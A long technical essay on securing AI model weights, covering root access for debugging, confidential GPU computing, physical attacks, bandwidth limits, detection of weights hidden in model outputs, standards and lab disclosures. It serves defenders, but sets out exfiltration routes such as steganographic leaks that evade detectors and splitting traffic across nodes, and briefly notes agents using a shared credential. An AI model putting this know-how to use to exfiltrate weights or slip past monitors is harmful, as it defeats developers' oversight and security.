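Driver faults are the hardest problem to handle without permanent root access. To find one, an engineer may have to trace the kernel, load a modified driver or examine a copy of the machine's memory. These methods need privileges equivalent to root. Each step depends on the result of the last, so a broker can't list the commands in advance and an approver can't judge them. The engineer can also use these methods to read the job's memory, including any weights in it.

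The best solution is to remove the weights, and every credential that leads to them, before giving the engineer root:

1. Drain the node. This ends the job and frees its memory, but doesn't necessarily erase it.
2. Have the broker collect the driver's crash data. In *Xid 79 Error*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, the driver's log includes an instruction to do this as root before unloading the kernel module. NVIDIA says that the script can take up to an hour. Someone should check the output before it leaves the protected systems.
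3. Remove the node from the cluster, revoke its certificates and block its access at the weight store, since storage credentials can outlast the job.
4. Erase the local disk and power cycle the node into a debugging image, on a network that can't reach the weight store or the control plane. On Slurm, this image must not contain the cluster's shared authentication key.
5. Grant the engineer root for as long as the work requires.
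6. Reinstall the node, check its firmware and issue new credentials before it rejoins the cluster.

As with profiling, the engineer can then use a model with random weights, which should reproduce many driver faults. Removing the node for a week reduces the training cluster's capacity by only 0.1 percent that week.

Some faults disappear after a reboot or occur only when all 1,000 nodes work together. An engineer investigating such a fault may need root on a node that still holds weights. If the fault also occurs in training, the engineer should study it on a training node whose job has stopped, because that node holds only a fragment of the model. The company can still disconnect the node from other networks, withdraw its credentials and have a second engineer watch the session. But it should treat the session as direct access to the weights when deciding whether to approve it.

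## Protecting weights from an administrator who has root

Brokers and temporary grants control only the people who have to go through them. On rented servers, the cloud provider's staff administer the host underneath the developer's virtual machines. Anyone with root on that host can copy a virtual machine's memory while a model is running and take the weights from it. An intruder who gets root on a host the developer owns can do the same. Encryption in the weight store doesn't protect weights that a job has already loaded into memory.

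Confidential computing uses hardware to stop the host's administrator from reading a running program's memory. If that fails and a thief reads the weights, a limit on outbound traffic can still slow down their transfer out of the system.

### Loading a model on a confidential GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs (such as the H100) and extended it on Blackwell (such as the B200 and B300). It has published few technical details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, therefore reconstructed much of the design by observing how NVIDIA's driver communicates with an H100. With the key release that a developer has to add, a serving job starts like this:

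1. The host starts a guest virtual machine using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the guest's private memory with a temporary key that the host's software never receives. It also records a measurement, which is a hash of the software that the guest started with.
2. The host assigns the GPU to the guest, and the GPU starts in confidential mode. It checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, then blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers.
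3. NVIDIA's driver inside the guest opens an authenticated session with the GPU. The two agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
4. The GPU signs an attestation report, using a key that it derives from an identity NVIDIA burned into the chip. A program in the guest checks the certificates behind the signature, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the firmware's hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. The processor signs a similar report about the guest.
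5. The guest sends the reports to the company's key service along with a new public key. The processor's report has to cover that public key and a random number that the service has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old report. If the measurements are on the approved list, the service encrypts the model's data key with the public key and returns it. Only this guest can decrypt it.
6. The guest downloads the encrypted model and decrypts it in its private memory. The GPU can't read that memory directly, so the guest encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in a shared staging buffer. The host can see this buffer but can't decrypt its contents. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it into its protected memory.
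7. The GPU computes with the unencrypted weights and encrypts whatever it sends back to the guest.

Attested key release lets the company control where its model can run. A cloud administrator can copy the encrypted file to another machine, but the key service won't release the key to a machine that can't produce the right reports. The company has to keep the approved list current. If the list still includes last year's guest image, an attacker can start that image and exploit a flaw the company has since fixed.

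Gu and colleagues tested the GPU's firewall by reading all 16 MB of its register space from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 0.02 percent did (1,042 registers), and NVIDIA doesn't document what most of those registers do. They also found that the host could see unencrypted information about the driver's commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of the commands. These problems can reveal or disrupt a job's activity but don't directly expose the weights. However, part of NVIDIA's software is closed-source, and the researchers couldn't determine how well it protects its transfers.

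### Who can still read the weights

| Person or program | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Root on the host, including the cloud provider's staff | Can read the weights | Can't read them without a flaw or a physical attack |
| Someone who escapes from another guest to the host | Can read the weights | Same as root on the host |
| Root inside the guest | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |
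| NVIDIA's driver inside the guest | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |
| Whoever builds the guest image and approves its measurement | Can add code that reads the weights | Can add code that reads the weights |

The company also has to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, because their signatures are the only evidence that the hardware is genuine. The host can still switch the guest off, because confidential computing doesn't protect availability.

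The driver is the weakest of these trusted parts. As in an ordinary virtual machine, a job that exploits a driver flaw gets root in the guest and can read the weights. Attestation can at least confirm that the guest started with a patched driver.

Cluster software can also give administrators access to the guest again. If the kubelet runs inside the guest and accepts commands from the control plane, a Kubernetes administrator can open a shell in the serving pod. The attestation reports will still look normal, because they describe only how the guest started. The guest image therefore has to refuse such commands, and the key service should approve only images that do.

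In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) judge current GPUs inadequate. On Blackwell GPUs, they write, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's protected environment. They want the accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that even someone with root on the host can't override it. They add that current hardware can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data.

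Because of this dependence, a flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP can undo the GPU's protection too. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on flaws in the two systems. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed keeping weights encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU. In the sequence above, however, the weights are unencrypted in the guest's memory first, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection doesn't need to attack the GPU.

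### Using several GPUs

The example model needs eight GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its NVLink traffic. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang explain that Hopper's multi-GPU mode instead assigns the whole group of connected GPUs to one guest and treats the links between them as private.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink, so several guests can share the switches. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell also encrypts its memory, while Yin and Wang describe the memory as unencrypted behind a firewall. The difference matters little against a remote administrator, whom the firewall should block either way. It could matter against someone with laboratory equipment, although the memory is inside the GPU's package and hard to reach without destroying the chip.

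On a B300 server, Yin and Wang ran two confidential guests at once, each with two GPUs, and each guest could see only its own pair. But Fabric Manager, the program that sets up the switches, still ran on the host. A guest can check that its links are working and encrypted, but it can't verify which version of Fabric Manager configured them or where the switches send its traffic. In the example, the only guest has all eight GPUs, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

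### Performance

The newest measurements come from two pairs of authors who work at confidential computing companies, so independent tests would be welcome. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared confidential and ordinary virtual machines on one server with eight B200s and Intel TDX, using the same disks and GPUs for both sides of each comparison. Yin and Wang tested a B300 server and ran most tests once.

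| Workload | GPUs | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serving on one GPU** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 B200 | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 1 B300 | 13–26% | Yin and Wang |
| GPT-OSS-120B, limited request rate | 1 B300 | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
| **Serving on several GPUs** | | | |
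| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model | 8 B200s | About 3%, or 14% for short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
| **Training on several GPUs** | | | |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 8 B200s | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |

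The serving figures are lost throughput, and the training figures are the extra time per step.

The single-GPU results range from almost nothing to 39 percent because the lost time goes into communication between the guest and the GPU, while the GPU's calculations hardly slow down. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8 percent of their normal speed. Asad and Grunseid found that each command the guest sends takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a serving program may send almost 200 commands for every step of text generation. Serving software is also designed to copy the previous step's results while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, these copies block the program, so the GPU sits idle.

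Software changes can fix most of the slowdown from confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid combined many commands into one and moved the copying to a separate thread. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the loss on one workload by turning off a scheduling option in vLLM, a popular serving program. A developer should test its own serving software before deciding that confidential computing is too slow.

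Confidential computing also slows the loading of weights. The standard loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 63 GB of weights, onto a confidential B300. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by sending the data through several encrypted channels at once. Each GPU in the example holds 125 GB, so at the standard loader's speed a serving node would need more than nine minutes to start, even if all eight GPUs loaded in parallel.

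With several GPUs, the main overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between them, which software can reduce but not eliminate. A 3 percent loss across the example's 50 serving nodes is like losing one or two nodes. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping a cloud provider's administrators away from the company's most valuable file. The loss would be larger for a service that mostly gives short answers.

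The case for using confidential mode on the main training run is much weaker. Making each step 13 percent longer slows training about as much as losing 900 of the 8,000 training GPUs. The real loss would probably be larger, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single server and didn't measure traffic between nodes. They note that confidential mode blocks RDMA directly to GPU memory, so data has to travel through the CPUs and their encrypted staging buffers at both ends. A newer standard, TDISP, is meant to let GPUs and network cards join the guest's protected environment and exchange data directly, but the tested systems didn't support it yet.

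### Physical attacks

A cloud provider's staff can also open the server. In October 2025, TEE.fail demonstrated an attack that places a device between a server's processor and its memory modules, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and records the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looked the same when encrypted. The attack used these repetitions to recover secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including keys for signing attestation reports.

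A stolen attestation key is worse than a single stolen memory image because the thief can use it to sign false reports. The company's key service would then send the model's data key to an unprotected machine. Without breaking into the GPU, the researchers showed that false reports could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing.

The chip makers generally responded that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues likewise note that commercial threat models exclude them. That fairly describes what the vendors promise, but customers may easily expect more when they are told their data will be protected from the cloud provider. Confidential computing protects well against an administrator who logs in remotely, but much less well against one who has a few days of unsupervised physical access to the server and the tools to open it.

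A company can limit the damage by making its key service accept only processors and GPUs in its own inventory, so that a thief can't use a key extracted from a server bought secondhand. The company still needs locked racks, cameras and two-person access for the servers in that inventory. On rented hardware, it has to rely on the provider for these protections.

### Servers that nobody can log in to

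Confidential computing doesn't limit what root can do inside the guest, so the next step is to build a guest in which nobody can become root after it starts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is the best-known example. It runs AI requests from Apple's devices on servers with Apple's own chips, and is mainly meant to protect users' data from Apple's staff. The servers have no remote shell or interactive debugging tools. Only logs and measurements that Apple defined in advance can leave them.

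Apple publishes the software images for these servers, and outside researchers can inspect them. It records the images' measurements in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite. Before sending a request, a user's device checks that the server's attested software appears in the log, then encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. If Apple's chips and signing keys are sound, this proves to an outsider that the server is running published software, but not that the software is free of flaws.

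*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), applies similar ideas to AI models in general. In its design, customers' prompts and the developer's weights stay encrypted until they reach an attested environment, and a key service gives the keys only to approved software. The paper also covers accelerators that have no confidential mode, where a protected environment on the CPU has to control access to the accelerator.

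Such a system can prove to a customer that a program with a particular hash handles the prompt, and prove to the model's owner that only this program gets the weights. But a hash means little to a customer who can't examine the program. AI developers have commercial reasons to keep their serving software secret, so customers may have to rely on an auditor who has seen the code and can confirm its hash. A developer protecting its own weights doesn't have this problem, because it can inspect its own software.

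Both designs make debugging harder. An engineer can't log in to investigate a server that produces wrong answers once a day. The logs contain only what someone thought to include, and adding one more measurement means building, reviewing and approving a new image. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode also disables GPU profiling and fine-grained timers, because these could leak protected data. Engineers have to measure performance from the CPU's side or reproduce the problem on an ordinary node.

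Random weights are useful for debugging too, but they won't reproduce faults that depend on the real weights or on customers' prompts. The company needs a special debugging image that can load the real model for those faults, and the key service should accept that image only after two people approve it. Without such a procedure, someone will probably add a hidden shell to the production image during an outage.

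### Limits on outbound data

Even if all of these protections fail, a thief still has to get the weights out of the building to use them. Sending the example model's 1 TB (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second but about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. If a device outside the nodes limits outbound traffic to the lower rate, having root on every node doesn't help the thief get around it, because the device doesn't check accounts or permissions.

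Compressing the weights reduces the amount of data a thief has to copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) claim in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress it 16- to 100-fold, although they demonstrated the 16-fold figure on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

| Data to send | 100 Gbit/s | 10 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
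| Full model, 1 TB | 80 seconds | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| Half a byte per parameter, 250 GB | 20 seconds | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 16-fold compression, 62.5 GB | 5 seconds | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| 100-fold compression, 10 GB | Under 1 second | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |

A company that wants a week to notice a theft therefore can't assume that 10 megabits per second is slow enough. It should calculate the limit from the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

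The limit also has to apply to the total traffic across all routes. If each of the 50 serving nodes may send 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls all of them can send a fiftieth of the model from each and finish in under four and a half hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with 10,000 servers. Backups, log collection and the management network for the nodes' BMCs are routes too, and an intruder will use any that bypasses the limiter. A network limit also can't prevent someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

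Legitimate traffic determines how low the limit can go. Suppose each serving node produces 5,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes of text per token. The 50 nodes then send 1 MB of text per second, or 8 megabits. A limit of 10 megabits per second would be just enough, as long as the nodes send plain text and a gateway outside the limiter adds the formatting and network overhead for customers. Images, audio or video would need a much higher limit.

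The company can lower the limit by compressing the answers before they reach the limiter. In earlier work, language models compressed text to roughly a tenth of its size, and Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, doubled the compression with models adapted to particular subjects. At a tenth, the example's answers would fit within a limit of 1 megabit per second, and sending out the full model would take 93 days. This would take extra computation, because the company has to run a model on each side of the limiter.

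A training cluster sends almost nothing to the outside world during a run, so its outbound bandwidth limit can be much lower than the serving cluster's. But the finished model has to reach the serving nodes, and at 10 megabits per second the promoter would need more than nine days to deliver it. The company can put both clusters behind the same limiter or carry the released model between them on an encrypted drive.

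### Data hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder on a serving node can also hide pieces of the weights in answers to customers, perhaps by choosing between words that fit equally well. The traffic then stays within the limit and looks normal. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking the answers on a separate, isolated server. This server runs the same model with the same random seed (the number that determines its random choices between words) and looks for words the model was unlikely to choose. Checking a finished answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process all the words at once.

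On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the information that an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has to protect one more machine.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the alarm so that the company can check it after every answer without accumulating false positives. The method quickly detected intruders who ignored the random seed. But within the 250 answers tested, it missed some intruders who used the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

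At 0.03 bits per token, the example's serving nodes could leak 7,500 bits per second. Leaking the full model at that rate would take about 34 years, or about four months if it were compressed 100-fold. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weights from a backup would need only that key to decrypt them. Slow leaks are therefore a greater danger to keys than to weights, and the company should keep data keys out of the serving guest's memory once the model has loaded.

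### SL5's Weight Enclaves

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts systems with direct access to the most sensitive models in Weight Enclaves, isolated areas of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, even for other parts of the same network. Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to choose the rate based on the model's size and their expected attackers, and list the right threshold as an open question.

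The draft assumes that a model is much larger than the output that must cross the boundary, and it requires other controls where that isn't true. Companies can reduce the output by processing it inside the enclave, such as by sending only a model's final answer without its reasoning. Each enclave must be in a single building, and anything too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that these requirements could make training across several sites infeasible.

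A bandwidth limit in a switch's settings still depends on permissions, because an administrator can change it. The draft therefore calls for hardware enforcement. A simple form is a network link that physically can't run faster than 10 megabits per second. To replace the link, someone has to bring different equipment into the room, which guards and cameras can catch much more easily than a changed setting.

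## What standards require and what laboratories report

The European Union and California require some AI developers to address the security of their model weights but leave most of the details to the companies. No law limits how many people may have root on a training node. Voluntary standards are more specific. Outsiders know about actual practice mainly from the companies' own statements, former employees and press reports of unpublished assessments.

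### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report defines each security level by the attackers it would probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, and SL3 organized cybercrime groups and insiders. SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and SL5 their top-priority ones. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarized it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The summary describes the report's recommended systems as preliminary benchmarks that roughly achieve each level, so companies and assessors could easily disagree about which level a company had reached.

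RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for the third level, adapted from NIST's catalog. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a company can introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, so limits on staff permissions start to matter most at this level.

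A list of controls makes progress easier to measure, but the number completed is a poor guide to safety. In the example, a researcher who can edit the build pipeline can reach every model, even if the company has implemented the other 261 controls perfectly.

The wording of a control can also leave the important decisions to the company. Another 2026 guide from RAND includes two controls on access to weights. Under MW.ACA-1, companies should encrypt weights and restrict access to authorized personnel, and under MW.ACA-2, they should use role-based and privilege-based controls. A company could arguably satisfy both by creating a role called "researcher", authorizing it to read the weights and assigning the role to 500 people.

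### NIST's least-privilege control

AC-6, the least-privilege control in NIST's catalog, is more demanding because it ties each permission to a task. Several numbered additions make the rule easier to apply to a cluster:

- **AC-6(2)** requires people with privileged accounts to use an ordinary account for work that doesn't involve security functions.
- **AC-6(5)** restricts privileged accounts to people or roles that the organization names.
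- **AC-6(7)** requires regular reviews of whether users still need their privileges.
- **AC-6(9)** requires a log of each use of a privileged function.

The organization chooses the roles and how often to review them. One company could name three administrators and review them monthly, while another could name 40 and review them once a year. Both would have specified the roles and the review schedule, but the second would have to show that all 40 administrators need the access.

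AC-6 is part of NIST's baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, which US federal agencies must follow. A private AI developer normally doesn't have to follow them unless it handles such systems under a government contract.

NIST has also adapted its moderate baseline to supercomputers, in a high-performance computing overlay released as a draft in January 2025. The overlay adds guidance to 60 controls. It relies on an earlier NIST design that divides a cluster into four zones, for user logins, computing, storage and management. Administrators work through the management zone, which ordinary users can't enter. The design suits a training cluster well, but it does more to separate administrators from researchers than to limit what administrators can do.

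### Dual authorization and signed code at SL5

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, also builds on NIST's catalog and specifies some details the catalog leaves open. NIST's control AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve certain privileged commands, but lets the organization choose which ones. The draft directs companies to concentrate on operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted of five staff groups.

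The draft allows companies to enforce two-person approval with software or by splitting a secret between the two people. Splitting the secret is stronger because an attacker who takes over the approval software still can't act without both parts. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder and considering what happens when an emergency can't wait for a second person.

The draft's rules on code would change researchers' work more. Only tested and signed code may run inside a Weight Enclave, where systems have direct access to weights. The GPUs themselves must check the signatures, including those on the small programs that carry out individual calculations. The draft also forbids interactive coding environments inside the enclave.

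A researcher studying how the model represents a concept internally normally writes a few lines of code, looks at the result and then writes a few more. In an enclave, each change would have to be tested and signed first. Companies could prepare signed tools that accept different settings, but these would help only with questions someone had anticipated.

Outside the enclaves, the draft lets researchers and AI models run experiments without review in confined environments with limited privileges.

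This version of the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so it doesn't include AC-6. Thiergart and colleagues intend a later version to build on existing government baselines. They count misaligned AI models among the insider threats but leave measures specific to such models for later.

### European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers took effect a year later. The Act doesn't define "adequate" or mention root access.

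The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more precise. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The Code's security measures for unreleased weights include:

- a register of every device and location that stores them
- explicit authorization of only the people and software that need access, with an audit at least every six months
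- a limit on the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface
- encryption in storage and in transit, and confidential computing where it is technically feasible

A signatory to the Code may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written an example developer framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter (METR, 2025). It leaves some sections for the developer to complete, so two companies could follow the same outline and make very different commitments.

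California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security, and companies may redact details from the published framework to protect their security.

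SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but unauthorized access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Developers don't have to report a theft that harms no one under this provision, so SB 53 is a weak source of information about failed access controls.

The practical differences are clearest in the example's question of whether a company could let 40 engineers hold root permanently on all of its nodes.

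| Rule | Status for a private developer | Would it allow permanent root for 40 engineers? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-6 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Only if all 40 need it for their work |
| SL5 draft | Voluntary | Perhaps, but none of them could be able to act on the weights alone |
| EU AI Act | Binding for the most capable models | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Probably not, if temporary access would be enough |
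| SB 53 | Binding for large developers | Yes, unless the company's own framework forbids it |

Other industries have stricter arrangements. A separate RAND report looks at how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards, and considers what the US government and AI developers could learn from them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

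### What the laboratories disclose

In June 2024, OpenAI described AccessManager, an internal service that sends access requests to the people authorized to approve them. Access to storage holding model weights required more than one approval, and permission to use sensitive resources expired after a set time. The service also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to employees, so that they wouldn't request a broad one just because they knew its name.

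The design was sensible, but OpenAI's description covered how employees requested access and gave little detail about the permissions of its automation accounts. Two years later, OpenAI's agents used a credential that many research workloads shared, something that good controls on people don't prevent.

Google DeepMind's 2025 disclosures mostly describe its intentions. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with RAND's levels, with stricter ones for models that could automate AI research. Neither the framework nor the proposal by DeepMind researchers to limit unilateral access to weights gives the number of people with such access now.

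Anthropic was more specific when it introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It reported more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights, a list of programs allowed to run on staff computers, and limits on outbound bandwidth. An outsider could test all three of these measures, but the announcement was Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 standard about a week earlier. Its revised policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition seems to include an on-call engineer who can get root for two hours. Anthropic may well have had controls on such people, but meeting ASL-3 no longer required it to show that those controls would stop them.

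The exclusion still mattered in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. The company added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission is more useful than a list of controls because it identifies the attackers those controls probably won't stop.

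### Assessments by outsiders

In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the ratings to two unnamed people and notes that Reuters couldn't verify them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that neither is fully at level 3.

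These ratings are plausible, since Anthropic admits to similar weaknesses, but they don't show whether the missing controls concern root access, buildings or suppliers. If RAND is right that a company can implement level 3 within a year, both companies could close the reported gap fairly soon.

OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise common security certifications, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. An independent auditor carries out each assessment, but the company decides which systems to include. A customer would have to read the scope of the full report to find out whether the auditor examined the training cluster or only the customer-facing service.

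HITRUST, a US organization that runs a security certification program, has written requirements specifically for AI systems. One covers least-privilege access to training data, and another covers access to AI models. The example test for the training data requirement is whether the company uses measurements, reviews or audits to confirm that access follows its policies. Such tests can reveal that a company never checks its permissions, but they are less likely to reveal indirect access, such as through a monitoring account that can start privileged pods.

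### Wide access to code at OpenAI

In a November 2026 Reuters report published by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described wide internal access to its code and research. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to that code could see details of many sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

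Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes weren't always checked for security problems.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. OpenAI and one of the sources both said the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

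Both accounts can be true, because the first is mostly about code and ideas, while OpenAI's answer emphasizes weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalization the central principle for protecting research ideas. It means dividing information so that people see only the parts they need, and a shared repository works against that even if every weight file is secure.

Access to code can still lead to weights, because an intruder can search the code for credentials and flaws in the tools that handle weights. AI agents make this search much easier, so a repository's size and complexity no longer offer much protection. In July 2026, according to the same account, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.

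### Do access controls slow research?

Researchers have good reasons to dislike narrow permissions. They often can't predict which checkpoint or dataset they will need next, and an experiment that fails overnight because of a missing permission wastes their time and the cluster's. Even a small delay can matter in a close race. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His post is one person's account of what companies prioritize, and doesn't measure how much delay any control adds.

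OpenAI provides better evidence that security can be expensive and delay research. In August 2026, it wrote that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". After the July incident, it paused model inference in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. In mid-August, a significant number were still waiting. OpenAI also estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitors.

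The strictest security levels clearly restrict how a data center can be used. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running finished models, with fixed software, limited connectivity and little physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit the facilities' general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for a research cluster whose software changes every day.

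Supporters of least privilege can answer that much of the burden on OpenAI came from making changes late. Engineers had to redesign many workloads at once while researchers waited. If each kind of job had started with a narrow default role, the company would have needed fewer emergency changes. Narrow roles also don't have to involve more access requests, since a training job can automatically get access to its own run's folder without anyone's approval.

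A rough calculation shows why good default roles matter. Suppose the example company has 200 researchers, each of whom needs an extra permission twice a month and loses two hours of work each time. The company loses 9,600 hours a year, which costs $2.9 million at $300 an hour. If better default roles eliminate nine out of ten requests, the cost falls to $288,000.

Suppose a security failure stops all 8,000 training GPUs for two weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, the company loses about $5.4 million in computing time. The good roles would pay for themselves if they prevented one such stop every 18 years, while the bad ones would have to prevent one about every 22 months. These estimates leave out the work of designing the roles, the damage from a stolen model and the value of being two weeks ahead of a competitor.

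Neither side can show how many stops narrow roles would prevent. OpenAI's statement combines permissions with network isolation, sandboxes and monitoring, so nobody can use it to estimate the cost of permissions alone. The July incident involved previously unknown software flaws as well as broad access, so better roles would have stopped only part of it. The answer about late repairs seems to me like sound engineering advice, but no controlled comparison supports it.

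A company could answer much of the question itself by recording how long each access request takes, how many requests it refuses, and how many jobs fail because of a missing permission.

### What an auditor could test

An auditor can check, without seeing the weights, whether a company follows its own rules. Read access to the configuration and logs is enough for most tests, and company staff can run the rest while the auditor watches.

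To find unused permissions, the auditor compares what each account is allowed to do with what it did over the past 90 days. If run 17's service account has 14 permissions and used nine, someone should justify or remove the other five. An unused permission isn't automatically a mistake, because it might be needed only for a rare recovery. The test also misses permissions that an account uses but doesn't need.

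**Expired grants.** The auditor checks that grants that should have ended no longer have working credentials or open sessions. Even if 30 randomly chosen grants have all ended properly, as many as one in ten of the rest could plausibly still be active. With only 200 grants a year, the company can check them all automatically.

The number of people who can read the weights should include everyone who could get access without another person's help, even if no policy lists them as readers. Suppose six people have a role that can read the released model. Another five can open a shell in a serving pod, four can change the build pipeline alone, and three can edit the GPU Operator's configuration. If two people each appear on two of these lists, the total is 16, though the company might honestly have reported only the six who have the read role.

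**Nodes that accept privileged containers.** Kubernetes can check a request without creating anything. This command tests whether a researcher called alice could start a privileged pod in the training namespace:

```bash
kubectl run audit-test \
  --image=registry.example.com/test \
  --privileged --dry-run=server \
  --namespace=training \
  --as=alice --as-group=researchers
```

The API server should reject the request, and the auditor should read the error message to confirm that the security policy caused the rejection. Impersonating alice requires a powerful permission, so a cluster administrator should run the command. The auditor then repeats the test for other namespaces and accounts.

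The GPU Operator needs privileged containers, so all 1,000 training nodes on the example cluster may accept them from its namespace. A list of the people and programs that can start pods there is more useful than a count of the nodes that accept privileged containers.

Staff can test the separation between jobs by trying to read a released model with a training job's credential, or one training run's checkpoints with another run's credential. They should use a harmless test file with the same permissions as the real ones. They can also ask an engineer to try to approve the engineer's own request for root access, which the system should refuse.

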